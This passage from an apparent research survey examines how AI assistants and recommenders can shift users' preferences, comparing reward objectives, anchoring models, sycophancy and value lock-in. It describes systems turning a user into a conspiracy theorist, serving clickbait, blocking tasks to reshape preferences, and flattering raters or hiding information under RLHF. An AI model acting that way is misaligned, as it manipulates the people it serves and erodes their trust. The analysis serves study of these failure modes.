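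One option, which the paper calls real-time reward, is to score each step by Bob's mindset at that step. If Bob starts in his natural mindset and the AI always does nothing, the total is 10H. If it always shows him the theories, he scores the first step at −100 and each later one at +100, so the total is 100H − 200.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
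| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influence pays once the horizon exceeds two steps, because Bob is easier to please as a believer.

Even if these numbers are right, a defender of real-time reward can conclude that Bob is better off as a believer only by assuming that scores from different mindsets are on the same scale. In another example in the paper, a person gives inaction 5 and influence 0 in her first mindset, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in her second. In either mindset, she prefers inaction at every step. Yet over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because she scores everything higher in her second mindset. Real-time reward can therefore favour influence that the person opposes in every mindset she could have.

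Exaggerating would not reliably protect Bob either. If natural Bob scored the theories at −10,000 to keep the AI away, influenced Bob could raise his own score to cancel this, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

The developer could instead score every step by the preferences Bob has at the start. If he starts in his natural mindset, the AI leaves him alone however long the horizon is. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories, because he would return to his natural mindset if it stopped. If he recovered by chance, the AI would make him a conspiracy theorist again.

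Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It resembles, on a small scale, value lock-in, in which existing values become so fixed that even justified change is blocked. Asking Bob again every month may not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories each time. Using his initial preferences protects him only if the developer happens to learn them at a good moment.

### Influence compared with inaction

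To decide whether an AI has influenced Bob, Carroll and colleagues compare him with an inaction baseline, which is how his mindset would have developed had the AI done nothing. A policy π influences a person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction)

A policy influences a person if it changes how likely the person is to go through some sequence of mindsets. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person.

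Keeping Bob a believer counts as influence under this definition, because he would otherwise have stopped believing. Unintended side effects count too. However, if only some of the best policies influence the person, there is formally no incentive for influence, even though training could still produce one of those policies.

An AI can change a person's preferences without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot and a human deliver onions and plates, and the human comes to enjoy whichever task they do more. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a human who prefers delivering onions can earn more reward. A robot that maximizes real-time reward could therefore block the plates until a human who prefers them gives up and starts delivering onions. A robot that serves the human's initial preferences could instead block the onions, so that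 the human never learns to like delivering them.

The baseline is hard to apply because many systems have no option to do nothing; a news feed, for example, has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news that other users have voted up as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Changing preferences are easier to handle when the AI cannot affect them, as Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In their model, a human and an assistant share the same reward over many rounds. Only the human knows what she wants in each round, and the assistant has to work it out from her actions. Their algorithms guarantee that, over enough rounds, the pair's average reward comes close to at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. (The exact share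 is 1 − 1/e.)

The human's preferences may differ in every round, but the guarantee holds only if the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. The researchers prove that if later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits to what the assistant can learn. Their proof lets an adversary choose the preferences, which is harsher than dealing with real people. Still, scoring each round by the human's current preferences gives the assistant no incentive to influence them in the original setting, but only because the assistant cannot change what she will want.

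### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI serving someone's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change them, even though the new preferences don't count towards its objective. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he will hate it once he lives as a poet.

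An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. It scores every step by an ambition he no longer has, even though he loses 10 points for each step as a poet under his new preferences. The assistant gains nothing from changing his preferences, but it cannot fulfil his ambition without changing them. It would act the same way however many points he lost as a poet.

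An assistant that maximizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because his unhappiness would count against it. Real-time reward therefore works well for Derek, even though it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while the objective that protected natural Bob makes Derek miserable. Some people would think a life in art is worth Derek's unhappiness, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that readers may disagree with their verdicts.

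### Why changing the horizon is not enough

Influencing Bob is only worthwhile from the third step, so a developer might try to prevent it by shortening the system's planning horizon. This stops some kinds of influence. A system that plans one step ahead cannot learn a manipulation that takes five steps, and it won't accept a loss now for a gain later.

But some influence increases reward immediately. In the paper's clickbait example, a recommender can offer news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so later ones earn less. Suppose news earns 5 points and clickbait earns 8, but either earns only 1 once the user is disillusioned. With a horizon of one step, the system picks clickbait. With a horizon of two, starting with clickbait earns 9 points in total, while starting with news earns at least 10. A longer horizon therefore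 helps in this example, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a system that plans towards a known last step will still offer clickbait on that step, because there is no later reward to lose.

Lengthening the horizon brings back the problem with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple cases with two mindsets, where each action's outcome is certain and the person cannot return to the first mindset after leaving it. Suppose some policy earns more reward per step in the long run after the person's mindset changes than any policy could earn without that change. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person's mindset.

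An AI that changes the person loses a limited number of points once, then gains extra points at every step. If it loses 1,000 points and then gains one extra point per step, the gains equal the loss after 1,000 steps. Over a long enough horizon, the gains outweigh the original person's objection, however strong it is.

The theorem does not show that the change is bad, since teaching someone to enjoy reading could meet the same condition. It also cannot show how often real people meet that condition. But the condition requires only that the person be easier to please afterwards, not anything as dramatic as a conspiracy theory.

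There is no general rule about whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon. In one example, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, it is best at every odd horizon and at no even one. These examples are contrived, but a real recommender has many ways to influence people at once. Lengthening its horizon to get rid of clickbait might let it learn how to make people addicted.

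It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender that picks one video at a time can look short-sighted and still end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. This happens if it picks whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and the company keeps retraining it on the results until its predictions are accurate enough.

Users also have planning horizons. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to start on something but impulsively how long to continue. For example, a woman at work wants calm music, but she listens for longer when the service plays a favourite singer who distracts her. If, once she starts, she would listen to the singer for 30 minutes and to calm music for 10, a service that maximises listening time will favour the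 singer unless she turns the singer down more than two-thirds of the time. Each time she does so, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better suggestions later.

Shirali finds that only users who look far enough ahead can steer the service in this way, while the others end up serving its objective. Giving users a mildly tiresome way to signal disinterest, such as an extra click, reduces how far ahead they need to look. But the model assumes that users' interests stay fixed during a session. Once Bob had become a believer, he would use any foresight he had to get more conspiracy theories.

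### Eight objectives compared

Since no horizon removes every influence incentive, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose preferences count.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the system looks for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The highest total when each step is scored by the preferences held at that step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
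| Final reward | The person's at the end | The highest total when all steps are scored by the final preferences | Influences Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The highest total when all steps are scored by the initial preferences | Traps Bob if he starts out influenced, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The highest total when each step is scored by the preferences expected at that step under inaction | Pushes Derek into poetry, and gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they otherwise would |
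| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step | The highest real-time reward among policies that do not influence the person | Rules out good influence along with bad, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now | The highest score for the next step alone | Offers clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person that the developer considers correct | The highest total when all steps are scored by that version | Requires someone to choose the version, and can still change the person away from it |
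| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | A policy that no version scores below inaction, and that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another | Often permits only inaction |

Four of these correspond roughly to the candidate targets introduced earlier. Initial reward corresponds to a snapshot of current preferences, real-time reward to a continually updated record of them, and final reward to adapted preferences. Privileged reward could correspond to reflectively stable preferences if the developer knew what they were.

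Many developers have unintentionally chosen one of these objectives. Recommenders that maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences once and then planned whole conversations around them would come closest to initial reward. It might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

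Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify. If each token (roughly a word) counts as a step, it resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading all of it. If each answer counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. The raters are often not the users, so the system may gain from influencing the raters, for example by flattering them or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues say all these matches depend on simplifying assumptions. Without those assumptions, training would blend the preferences of many people in many mindsets, and they see no reason to expect that blend to strike the right balance.

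Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the bad outcome in all three examples (Bob, Derek and clickbait), and they do so by choosing inaction or the default news each time. This comparison leaves out privileged reward because its result depends on which version the developer picks.

### Requiring every version of a person to agree

ParetoUD deserves a closer look, because it allows an AI to influence people without anyone having to decide which of their preferences are the right ones. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the AI could bring about considers it at least as good as inaction:

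EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, with every step scored according to mindset θ. "Pareto" refers to the second requirement in the table, which prevents the system from doing nothing when a better option is available.

The test works well for Taylor, who cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and whom the AI can persuade to do either. Undecided Taylor would be happy with either career, Taylor the cook prefers cooking, and Taylor the teacher prefers teaching. All three agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so both kinds of persuasion pass, but the test does not determine which one to choose.

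Bob's two versions agree on much less. Natural Bob's total falls by 110 points each time the AI shows him conspiracy theories instead of doing nothing, so any policy that ever influences him fails, however much influenced Bob would like it. Derek's unhappy version likewise rejects poetry.

Every version of Taylor that the AI could bring about has a veto, even those it never would. Suppose the AI could also persuade Taylor to love being undecided. That Taylor would prefer inaction to either career and so would veto both kinds of persuasion, even if the AI never intended to use its new ability. An AI that can change people in more ways must therefore satisfy more versions of them, and is allowed to do less to help.

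Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD as so conservative that it would probably often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues say much the same, and the criticism is fair. But Kanwal and Tran also claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which Taylor's case disproves. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, because it is at least as good as itself, but it fails the second requirement whenever every version prefers something else.

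An example in the paper's appendix suggests that the test can also be too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy, even though Charlie's score for his own life falls from −1 to −5 because he now worries more and still misses his target.

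The policy passes because each version of Charlie judges the amount of water by his own mindset. Calm Charlie is pleased by the thought of drinking two units and does not count the anxiety he would feel. Anxious Charlie is anxious whatever he drinks, so he also prefers two units to one. Neither version counts the change from calm to anxious. Carroll and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible and leave open whether the policy is acceptable. But the example shows that even a policy every version approves of can leave the person feeling worse.

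### The same numbers with a different story

The second example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is on her couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

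Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but would hesitate to say the same about Diana. If influencing Bob is wrong but nudging Diana is right, no rule based only on the mathematics can get both cases right, because their states, actions and rewards are identical.

One could object that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is good for people. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but they doubt that developers could measure everything relevant and put it into a reward function. A developer could write a separate rule for each of a few simple cases, but an assistant that talks to people about their politics, hobbies and friendships will encounter far too many cases for that.

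Kanwal and Tran extend the model by limiting how far an AI may move people's preferences. They measure the gap between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline, then cap both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time. The baseline need not be inaction. For an AI tutor, it might be how a student would develop with a human tutor.

This would permit some influence without requiring every version of the person to agree. But the caps limit good influence as well as bad. If the AI leads a student to love mathematics for life, that uses up the budget at every step, while misleading someone for an afternoon uses very little of it. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on each step to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the distance from the baseline, so a person could move the whole permitted distance in one step. The formula also compares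 averages, so it might register no influence from an AI that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities of all the paths a person's mindset could take.

Kanwal and Tran do not specify the size of the caps, the measure of distance or the baseline, and say that each choice involves a value judgement. They add four other conditions, including one against making people's factual beliefs less accurate. That condition could distinguish Bob from Diana if someone can establish which beliefs are false.

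Carroll and colleagues suggest a different addition, meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences change. In their model, people score the AI's actions but cannot directly score a change in their own mindset. With meta-preferences, calm Charlie could object to becoming anxious, and tired Diana could say that she welcomes a push even though she dislikes it at the time. But an AI could influence meta-preferences too. Influenced Bob may be glad that his views changed, and the developer would again have to decide whether to trust Bob's judgment from before or after the influence.

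## Aligning AI to current preferences

A developer who cannot decide whether to trust Bob's earlier or later judgment could defer to what he wants now. A serious argument for treating every user this way rests on three premises. Only people who exist now can consent to what an AI does for them. An AI can observe only current preferences. And an AI that acts on a prediction of what people will want later risks paternalism, overriding people's wishes for their own good.

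### Consent, observation and paternalism

When Alice orders fast food, her assistant can ask whether she is sure, but it cannot consult her future self. Adults sign mortgages and get tattoos based on their current preferences for the same reason.

The premise about consent also counts against aligning an assistant to a snapshot of someone's preferences. A year after Alice set up the assistant, we can no longer ask the Alice who wanted her burgers refused, and the present Alice wants one. Her advance agreement could still justify the refusal, but it covers only food. A company that froze all her preferences in the first week would not have her permission for the rest.

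Consent also means little if people cannot understand what they are agreeing to. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they cannot foresee. Years of daily conversation with an assistant might be one such experience. An assistant can also produce the consent it relies on, as when influenced Bob sincerely asks for more conspiracy theories. Some philosophers deny that the present self has special authority. Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues also cite, argues that a rational choice gives weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves.

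The premise about observation is false as stated, because an assistant observes what someone typed or chose in the past and has to infer what she prefers now. The models that Li and colleagues tested had to make the same kind of inference. It is often possible. Three people were told the user's earlier preference and read the conversation that mentioned a life event, and at least two of them picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. On a related but harder task, choosing the reply that suited the user, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, even when given only the relevant conversations.

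Better search did not solve the problem. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, compared with 22.1% expected from picking messages at random. Someone who announces a new job rarely mentions how she now likes to receive advice, so the announcement shares few words with a later question about advice. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, also reports that current models have difficulty with drifting preferences.

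A weaker premise still holds, which is that people can correct an AI only about their current preferences. If the assistant wrongly assumes that Alice still wants lentils, she can correct it tonight, but if it is wrong about what she will want in ten years, nobody can show the mistake until then.

Predicting what people will prefer need not be paternalistic, because it need not override their decisions. A doctor who warns that many patients regret an operation is making a prediction but still leaves the decision to the patient. Paternalism is a more serious worry with an AI, because an AI can make its own predictions come true. If an assistant expects Alice to come to love lentils and therefore orders nothing else, she may well come to love them as a result. Its developer could defend almost any influence on users by saying that the assistant had correctly predicted their later preferences.

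But sticking to current preferences can be paternalistic too. An assistant that follows a snapshot of Alice's preferences overrides what she wants now for the sake of a decision she no longer agrees with. Keeping the record up to date also involves guesses. If an assistant drops the Socratic questions because its user has become a chief executive, it is acting on a change she never confirmed, which it could avoid by asking her. Developers can therefore learn more from the premise about how an assistant should use its predictions than about whose preferences it should serve.

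### How quickly a snapshot goes stale

The three premises, as far as they hold, favour a record that the assistant keeps up to date. The advantage of a snapshot is that an assistant serving fixed preferences gains nothing just by making its user easier to please. But Carroll and colleagues showed that a snapshot can trap Bob if the developer takes it at a bad moment. A snapshot also goes out of date, and how soon depends on what it records.

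Lasting values change slowly. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed 1,209 German peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years and used up to 26 years of data on 19,566 people from the general population. In both groups, all four broad kinds of value in Schwartz's theory kept changing until about age 40. People came to care more about others and about security and tradition, and less about success and status. For the general population, the study inferred values from the importance people gave to things like having children or a successful career, rather than from Schwartz's questionnaires, so some of the change may reflect people's stage of life.

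By contrast, an eight-year study of 270 young adults, quoted in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, found "substantial stability" when the researchers had expected much potential for change. Both findings can be true if values drift a little each year. A snapshot of an adult's lasting values is probably a fair guide for several years if their surroundings are settled, and for longer after 40. But it can mislead within a year of a move to another country. A snapshot taken just after the move could be even worse, because it would preserve a concern for security that was about to fade.

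Everyday preferences can change within weeks. In a 13-week study by Li and colleagues, 17.5% of life events were followed by large shifts in preferences, using a cut-off of three points. The share would have been 46% with a cut-off of two points and 7% with a cut-off of four. Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training, so other people's preferences may change more or less.

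Momentary priorities can change within minutes, as they did in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) estimates that stable differences between people account for about 27% of the variation in how users express themselves psychologically, and that context matters two to three times as much. What Alice cares about at six o'clock may therefore be a poor guide to what she cares about at seven. If her assistant stores a momentary priority as one of her values, the record will be wrong even if her values never change.

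### A model of an assistant that lags behind

A record that an assistant updates too slowly has some of the faults of a snapshot. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of this problem. They simulated 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant, and described values as positions on 60 scales. The model tracks three things:

- V, the values a user holds
- M, the assistant's stored model of those values
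- E, the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions

The environment changes over time, either gradually or in sudden jumps. At each step, the assistant moves its stored model a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values:

M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

With λ = 0, the stored model is a snapshot. With λ = 1, it copies the user's latest values.

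The user's values also move. Experience pulls them a fraction w of the way towards the environment, and the assistant pulls them a fraction α of the way towards its stored model:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t))

Here α is the anchoring strength, or how hard the assistant pulls users towards its model of their past values. The full model adds small random changes and a pull towards the user's friends. The pull towards friends can be left out here because the researchers prove that it does not affect the population's average path when everyone faces the same environment.

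Suppose the environment moves in one direction by a distance v at every step. The user and the assistant eventually move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant's model moves by λ(V − M) per step, which must equal v, so it trails the user by v/λ. The user must also move by v per step, while the environment pulls her forward and the assistant pulls her back:

w(E − V) − α(v/λ) = v

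Solving for the user's distance behind the environment gives

lag = E − V = v(α + λ) / (λw)

The table uses the model's default values for the user's learning (w = 0.05) and the drift (v = 0.002). The last column divides the lag by v, which gives the number of steps the user is behind.

| Anchoring strength α | Assistant's learning rate λ | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 |
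| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 24 |

Even without any pull from an assistant, the user is 20 steps behind because she needs time to learn. An anchoring strength of 0.1 doubles this lag, and a strength of 0.5 multiplies it by six. If the assistant learns five times as fast, most of the extra lag disappears.

A snapshot does much worse. With λ = 0, the user follows the environment at only w / (α + w) of its speed (one third when α is 0.1), so she falls further behind at every step, without limit.

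These lags are hard to translate into real life. A step has no fixed length, so 40 steps could be 40 days or 40 years. The formula also applies only to a steady trend, whereas the environment in the simulations moves in a new random direction at each step, so its movements partly cancel out. The lags do modest harm in these examples. The model scores how well the user's values serve her as exp(−2 × lag²), where 1 is a perfect fit. A lag of 0.04 scores 0.997, and a lag of 0.24 scores 0.89.

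Fast learning also looks better in the model than it would in practice, because the simulated assistant observes the user's values exactly. A real assistant would get answers that vary with Alice's mood and the situation. If that variation is random from one step to the next, a record with λ = 0.1 retains about 5% of its variance, while one with λ = 0.5 retains 33%. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.08 to 0.048 but makes the noise variance in the record about six times as large. The model uses a single λ for everything, but an assistant could avoid some of this tradeoff by updating its record quickly for what Alice wants for dinner and slowly for how she ranks health and pleasure.

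### Shocks, stale assistants and sycophancy

Some changes are abrupt, as when a new technology suddenly makes old habits a disadvantage. In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues moved the environment by 0.8 and counted the steps until users' average outcome, part of which came through their assistants, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery was slower with stronger anchoring, and especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1, meaning that the assistant was forceful and had an outdated picture of its user.

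In another simulation, the environment shifted by 1.5 and the model ran for 120 more steps. Users with an anchoring strength (α) of 0.1 recovered fairly quickly, while those with 0.5 stayed far behind. The equations imply that, with the default learning rates, about 6% of the original gap remains after 120 steps when α is 0.1, and about 37% when α is 0.5.

The researchers describe the strongly anchored users as trapped, and link this to value lock-in. But their appendix proves that the effects of any single shock eventually die away, so these users recover slowly, at least as long as the assistant keeps learning. The proof does not cover a snapshot, which is an assistant that has stopped learning. In that case the user does get stuck. With λ = 0 and α = 0.1, she moves a third of the way to the new environment and stays there.

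One might expect people to stop using an assistant that holds them back. In the model, the probability that they use it depends only on how well it matches them:

P(use) = exp(−5 × (V − M)²)

In a steady drift, the gap between user and assistant is v/λ, which does not depend on α. The gap is 0.02 with the default settings, so users rely on the assistant 99.8% of the time, whether it keeps them 40 or 120 steps behind the environment. They have no reason to complain, because the assistant resembles them closely. The researchers call this a trust trap.

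Sycophancy, the tendency of AI to agree with users regardless of the facts, makes the trap harder to notice. The model represents it with a number s between 0 and 1 that shrinks the mismatch users perceive, so the 5 in the formula becomes 5(1 − s). If an assistant learns very slowly, with λ = 0.01, its gap from the user grows to 0.2. Without sycophancy, she uses it 82% of the time. With s = 0.9, she uses it 98% of the time, even though it is just as outdated.

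However, how much people use the assistant has only a limited effect in this model. It determines how many tasks the assistant carries out with its outdated picture of the user, but it isn't in the equation for the user's values. The assistant would therefore influence a user's values just as strongly if she stopped using it. In a more realistic model, people could reduce this influence by using the assistant less, and sycophancy would matter more because it would keep them from doing so.

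Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the assistant should weaken its pull when the user's values are far from what the environment requires. This works in their simulation only if the assistant also learns faster during that time. Otherwise its stored model stays near the old values and draws the user back to them once the pull returns to normal. To know when to weaken its pull, the assistant would have to know which values the environment requires, and the researchers concede that it could only estimate this indirectly. An assistant that decides when Alice needs to update her values is also making the kind of judgment that aligning to current preferences was supposed to leave to her.

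### What the model counts as success

In this model, values are better the closer they are to the environment. This is reasonable when someone has to learn the customs of a new workplace, but less so when a society becomes crueller. If an environment starts to reward people for informing on their neighbours, those who refuse longest get the lowest score. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift, such as the erosion of human rights, and that stronger anchoring might protect people in such cases. A lag of 120 steps would then be a benefit.

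This assumption also limits what we can conclude from their theorem that, under a steady drift, stronger anchoring makes users worse off. The theorem follows almost directly from the set-up, because anchoring can only pull users away from the environment, and only distance from the environment can make them worse off. In the model, the assistant cannot help its user resist an impulse or keep a promise to herself, which is what Alice originally wanted it for.

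In the basic model, the assistant can pull users only towards their own past values, but the experiments described earlier mostly found other kinds of influence. Writing assistants moved people towards positions they had not held, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that three different AI models moved people towards personal concerns. To allow for such influence, an extension of the basic model adds a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. If the stored model is drawn to the developer's values as strongly as to the user's, and α is 0.1, a user in a stable environment ends up halfway between the environment's values and the developer's. Faster learning by the assistant weakens this pull but does not remove it.

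### When AI moves the environment

The basic model treats the environment as changing on its own. But a person's social environment includes other people's expectations, and AI can change those even for someone who never uses it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI-generated peer reviews already affect the criteria applied to all scientific papers, including those written without AI.

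AI can also alter what people hear from one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a population whose messages pass through a biased AI system. As people respond to the altered messages and send their own, the bias grows. A small slant in each message could therefore have a large effect on the group's eventual opinion.

Tomašev and colleagues explore two related extensions. In one, the assistant filters what the user learns about the world. If half of what she learns reflects its stored model of her, her lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18. In the other, institutions gradually adjust to what people value, so users who lag behind also slow down the environment. The speed at which society changes is then

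speed = outside push / (1 + (k/w)(1 + α/λ))

where k is how quickly institutions follow the population. If k equals w and λ is 0.1, society changes at half the speed of the outside push when there is no anchoring, at a third when α is 0.1, and at a seventh when α is 0.5. Users might then look well adapted, because the environment has slowed down with them.

AI could just as well speed up change in the environment or turn it in a new direction. Suppose popular assistants lead many people to care more about personal success, and employers and friends come to expect it. Under the model, a user who went along with this would count as well adapted. The best assistant would be the one that updated its record fastest, even though the record would be following a change that AI had caused. Weak anchoring and fast learning, the model's remedies for lag, would both help the change spread.

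Technology's influence on what people want weakens the case for aligning AI to their current preferences. Deferring to those preferences respects people's authority only if the preferences are to some extent their own. If Alice's friends changed her mind about food, even a perfect record of her preferences would not show whether AI had altered what her friends said.

### Evidence for value lock-in

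*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that the feedback loop mentioned earlier, in which models learn from people whom earlier models influenced, could also lock in beliefs and values. Users become more confident in their opinions each time a model repeats them.

Their mathematical model shows how this can go wrong even if everyone is honest. A group of people try to estimate some quantity from imperfect measurements. They tell an AI what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI themselves. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report greater confidence next time, and pass that confidence on through the AI. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

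number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means considering someone else's belief as reliable as one's own. With 100 people, the group can go wrong if trust between the AI and each person is just above 0.1 in each direction, which Qiu and colleagues consider a weak requirement. But this assumes that the weight the AI gives each person doesn't depend on the number of people. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 among the 100 people, each would get 0.01, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The proof also concerns questions with a correct answer, so it applies more easily to beliefs about facts than to values.

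The team then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, each holding an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, the agents consulted an AI authority that had formed its view from theirs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played all the agents and the authority. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents received no new evidence from outside. The simulation shows that the loop can make opinions converge, but people with other sources of information may behave differently.

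Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The better evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches the team could study. A gradual change in who used the site would not easily explain sudden turns on those dates. Results on other measures matched less well for one switch. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six estimates pointed to less variety after new versions, but only two were statistically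 significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

Even a clear drop in variety would not establish lock-in. People might raise fewer moral and political topics because a new version was better at coding and they used it for that. Lock-in means that people would keep their views even when given good reasons to change them, and less variety does not show this. Measuring variety could also miss an important kind of influence, one that shifts a whole population's values in the same direction but leaves them as varied as before. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the chat groups' values moved in the same direction without any detectable increase in how similar people were to one another, though with 50 people in each group the experiment could have missed an increase.

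Nobody has yet traced the full loop in which an AI's output influences people's writing, which is then used to train later models (*The social consequences of AI delegation*, 2026). Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could test part of it by randomly varying what their chatbots tell users and following those users over time. Companies have the conversations and the control over their models needed for such an experiment. Outside researchers could run smaller versions with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

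## Aligning AI to the preferences people will have after adapting

A record of what people want now can be out of date, or it can reflect a change that AI caused. A developer could instead serve the preferences people will have once they have adapted, which is the final-reward objective in the formal model. The argument for this is that people will have to live with the result, and experience will have informed their later judgment. That judgment should therefore count, and perhaps be decisive.

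The argument works best in matters of taste. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, recalls telling a brother who loathed broccoli that he might learn to like it. The brother replied that he didn't want to like it, because then he would eat it, and he hated it. This reasoning is absurd, because if he will enjoy broccoli in two months, that is a good reason to serve it to him then. Pettigrew also imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at 90 if he pays £50 now. Erik would love the rides today but probably won't at 90, so his present enthusiasm is a poor reason to pay.

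In these cases only a preference changes. The brother values enjoying his food throughout, but he comes to enjoy different food. When adapting only changes how someone can get what she has always valued, her later preferences are the better guide. The argument is much weaker when her values change too.

### Who lives with the result

People live with a result after their preferences have adapted, but they have to work toward it while they still hold their earlier preferences. Pettigrew describes Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but has heard from other writers that this desire fades once the book is finished. If only her final preferences count, she has little reason to start. Yet it seems perfectly rational for her to write it, since every day of work brings her closer to what she values most at the time.

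Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, uses a harder case to ask whether a later self can always overrule an earlier one. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

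Someone who has received a promise can normally cancel it. Parfit (1984) compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells the troops to disregard any later contrary order, and then orders a retreat, which the troops should obey. An exception is when the person's judgment is clouded, as when a smoker makes a friend promise to withhold cigarettes and later begs for one. This exception doesn't cover the Russian, who is of sound mind. His wife can still plausibly consider herself bound, Parfit argues, because she made her promise to the young man, and her middle-aged husband is in an important sense someone else. On this view, what matters in survival is the psychological connections between different times, such as memories, intentions and character traits. These connections can be strong or weak, so we can describe one life as a series of selves, much as historians divide Russia's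 past into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

Alice also asked for help against her later self. If she orders a burger during a craving, she resembles the smoker, and her assistant has a reason to keep to her earlier request. If she calmly changes her mind a year later, she is more like the general. She would resemble the Russian only if healthy living had been so central to her that losing interest in it made her, in effect, another person. Parfit says such cases are rare and that no fixed criteria determine when a new self begins, so an assistant free to decide that a user had become someone else could use that as an excuse to ignore almost any change of mind.

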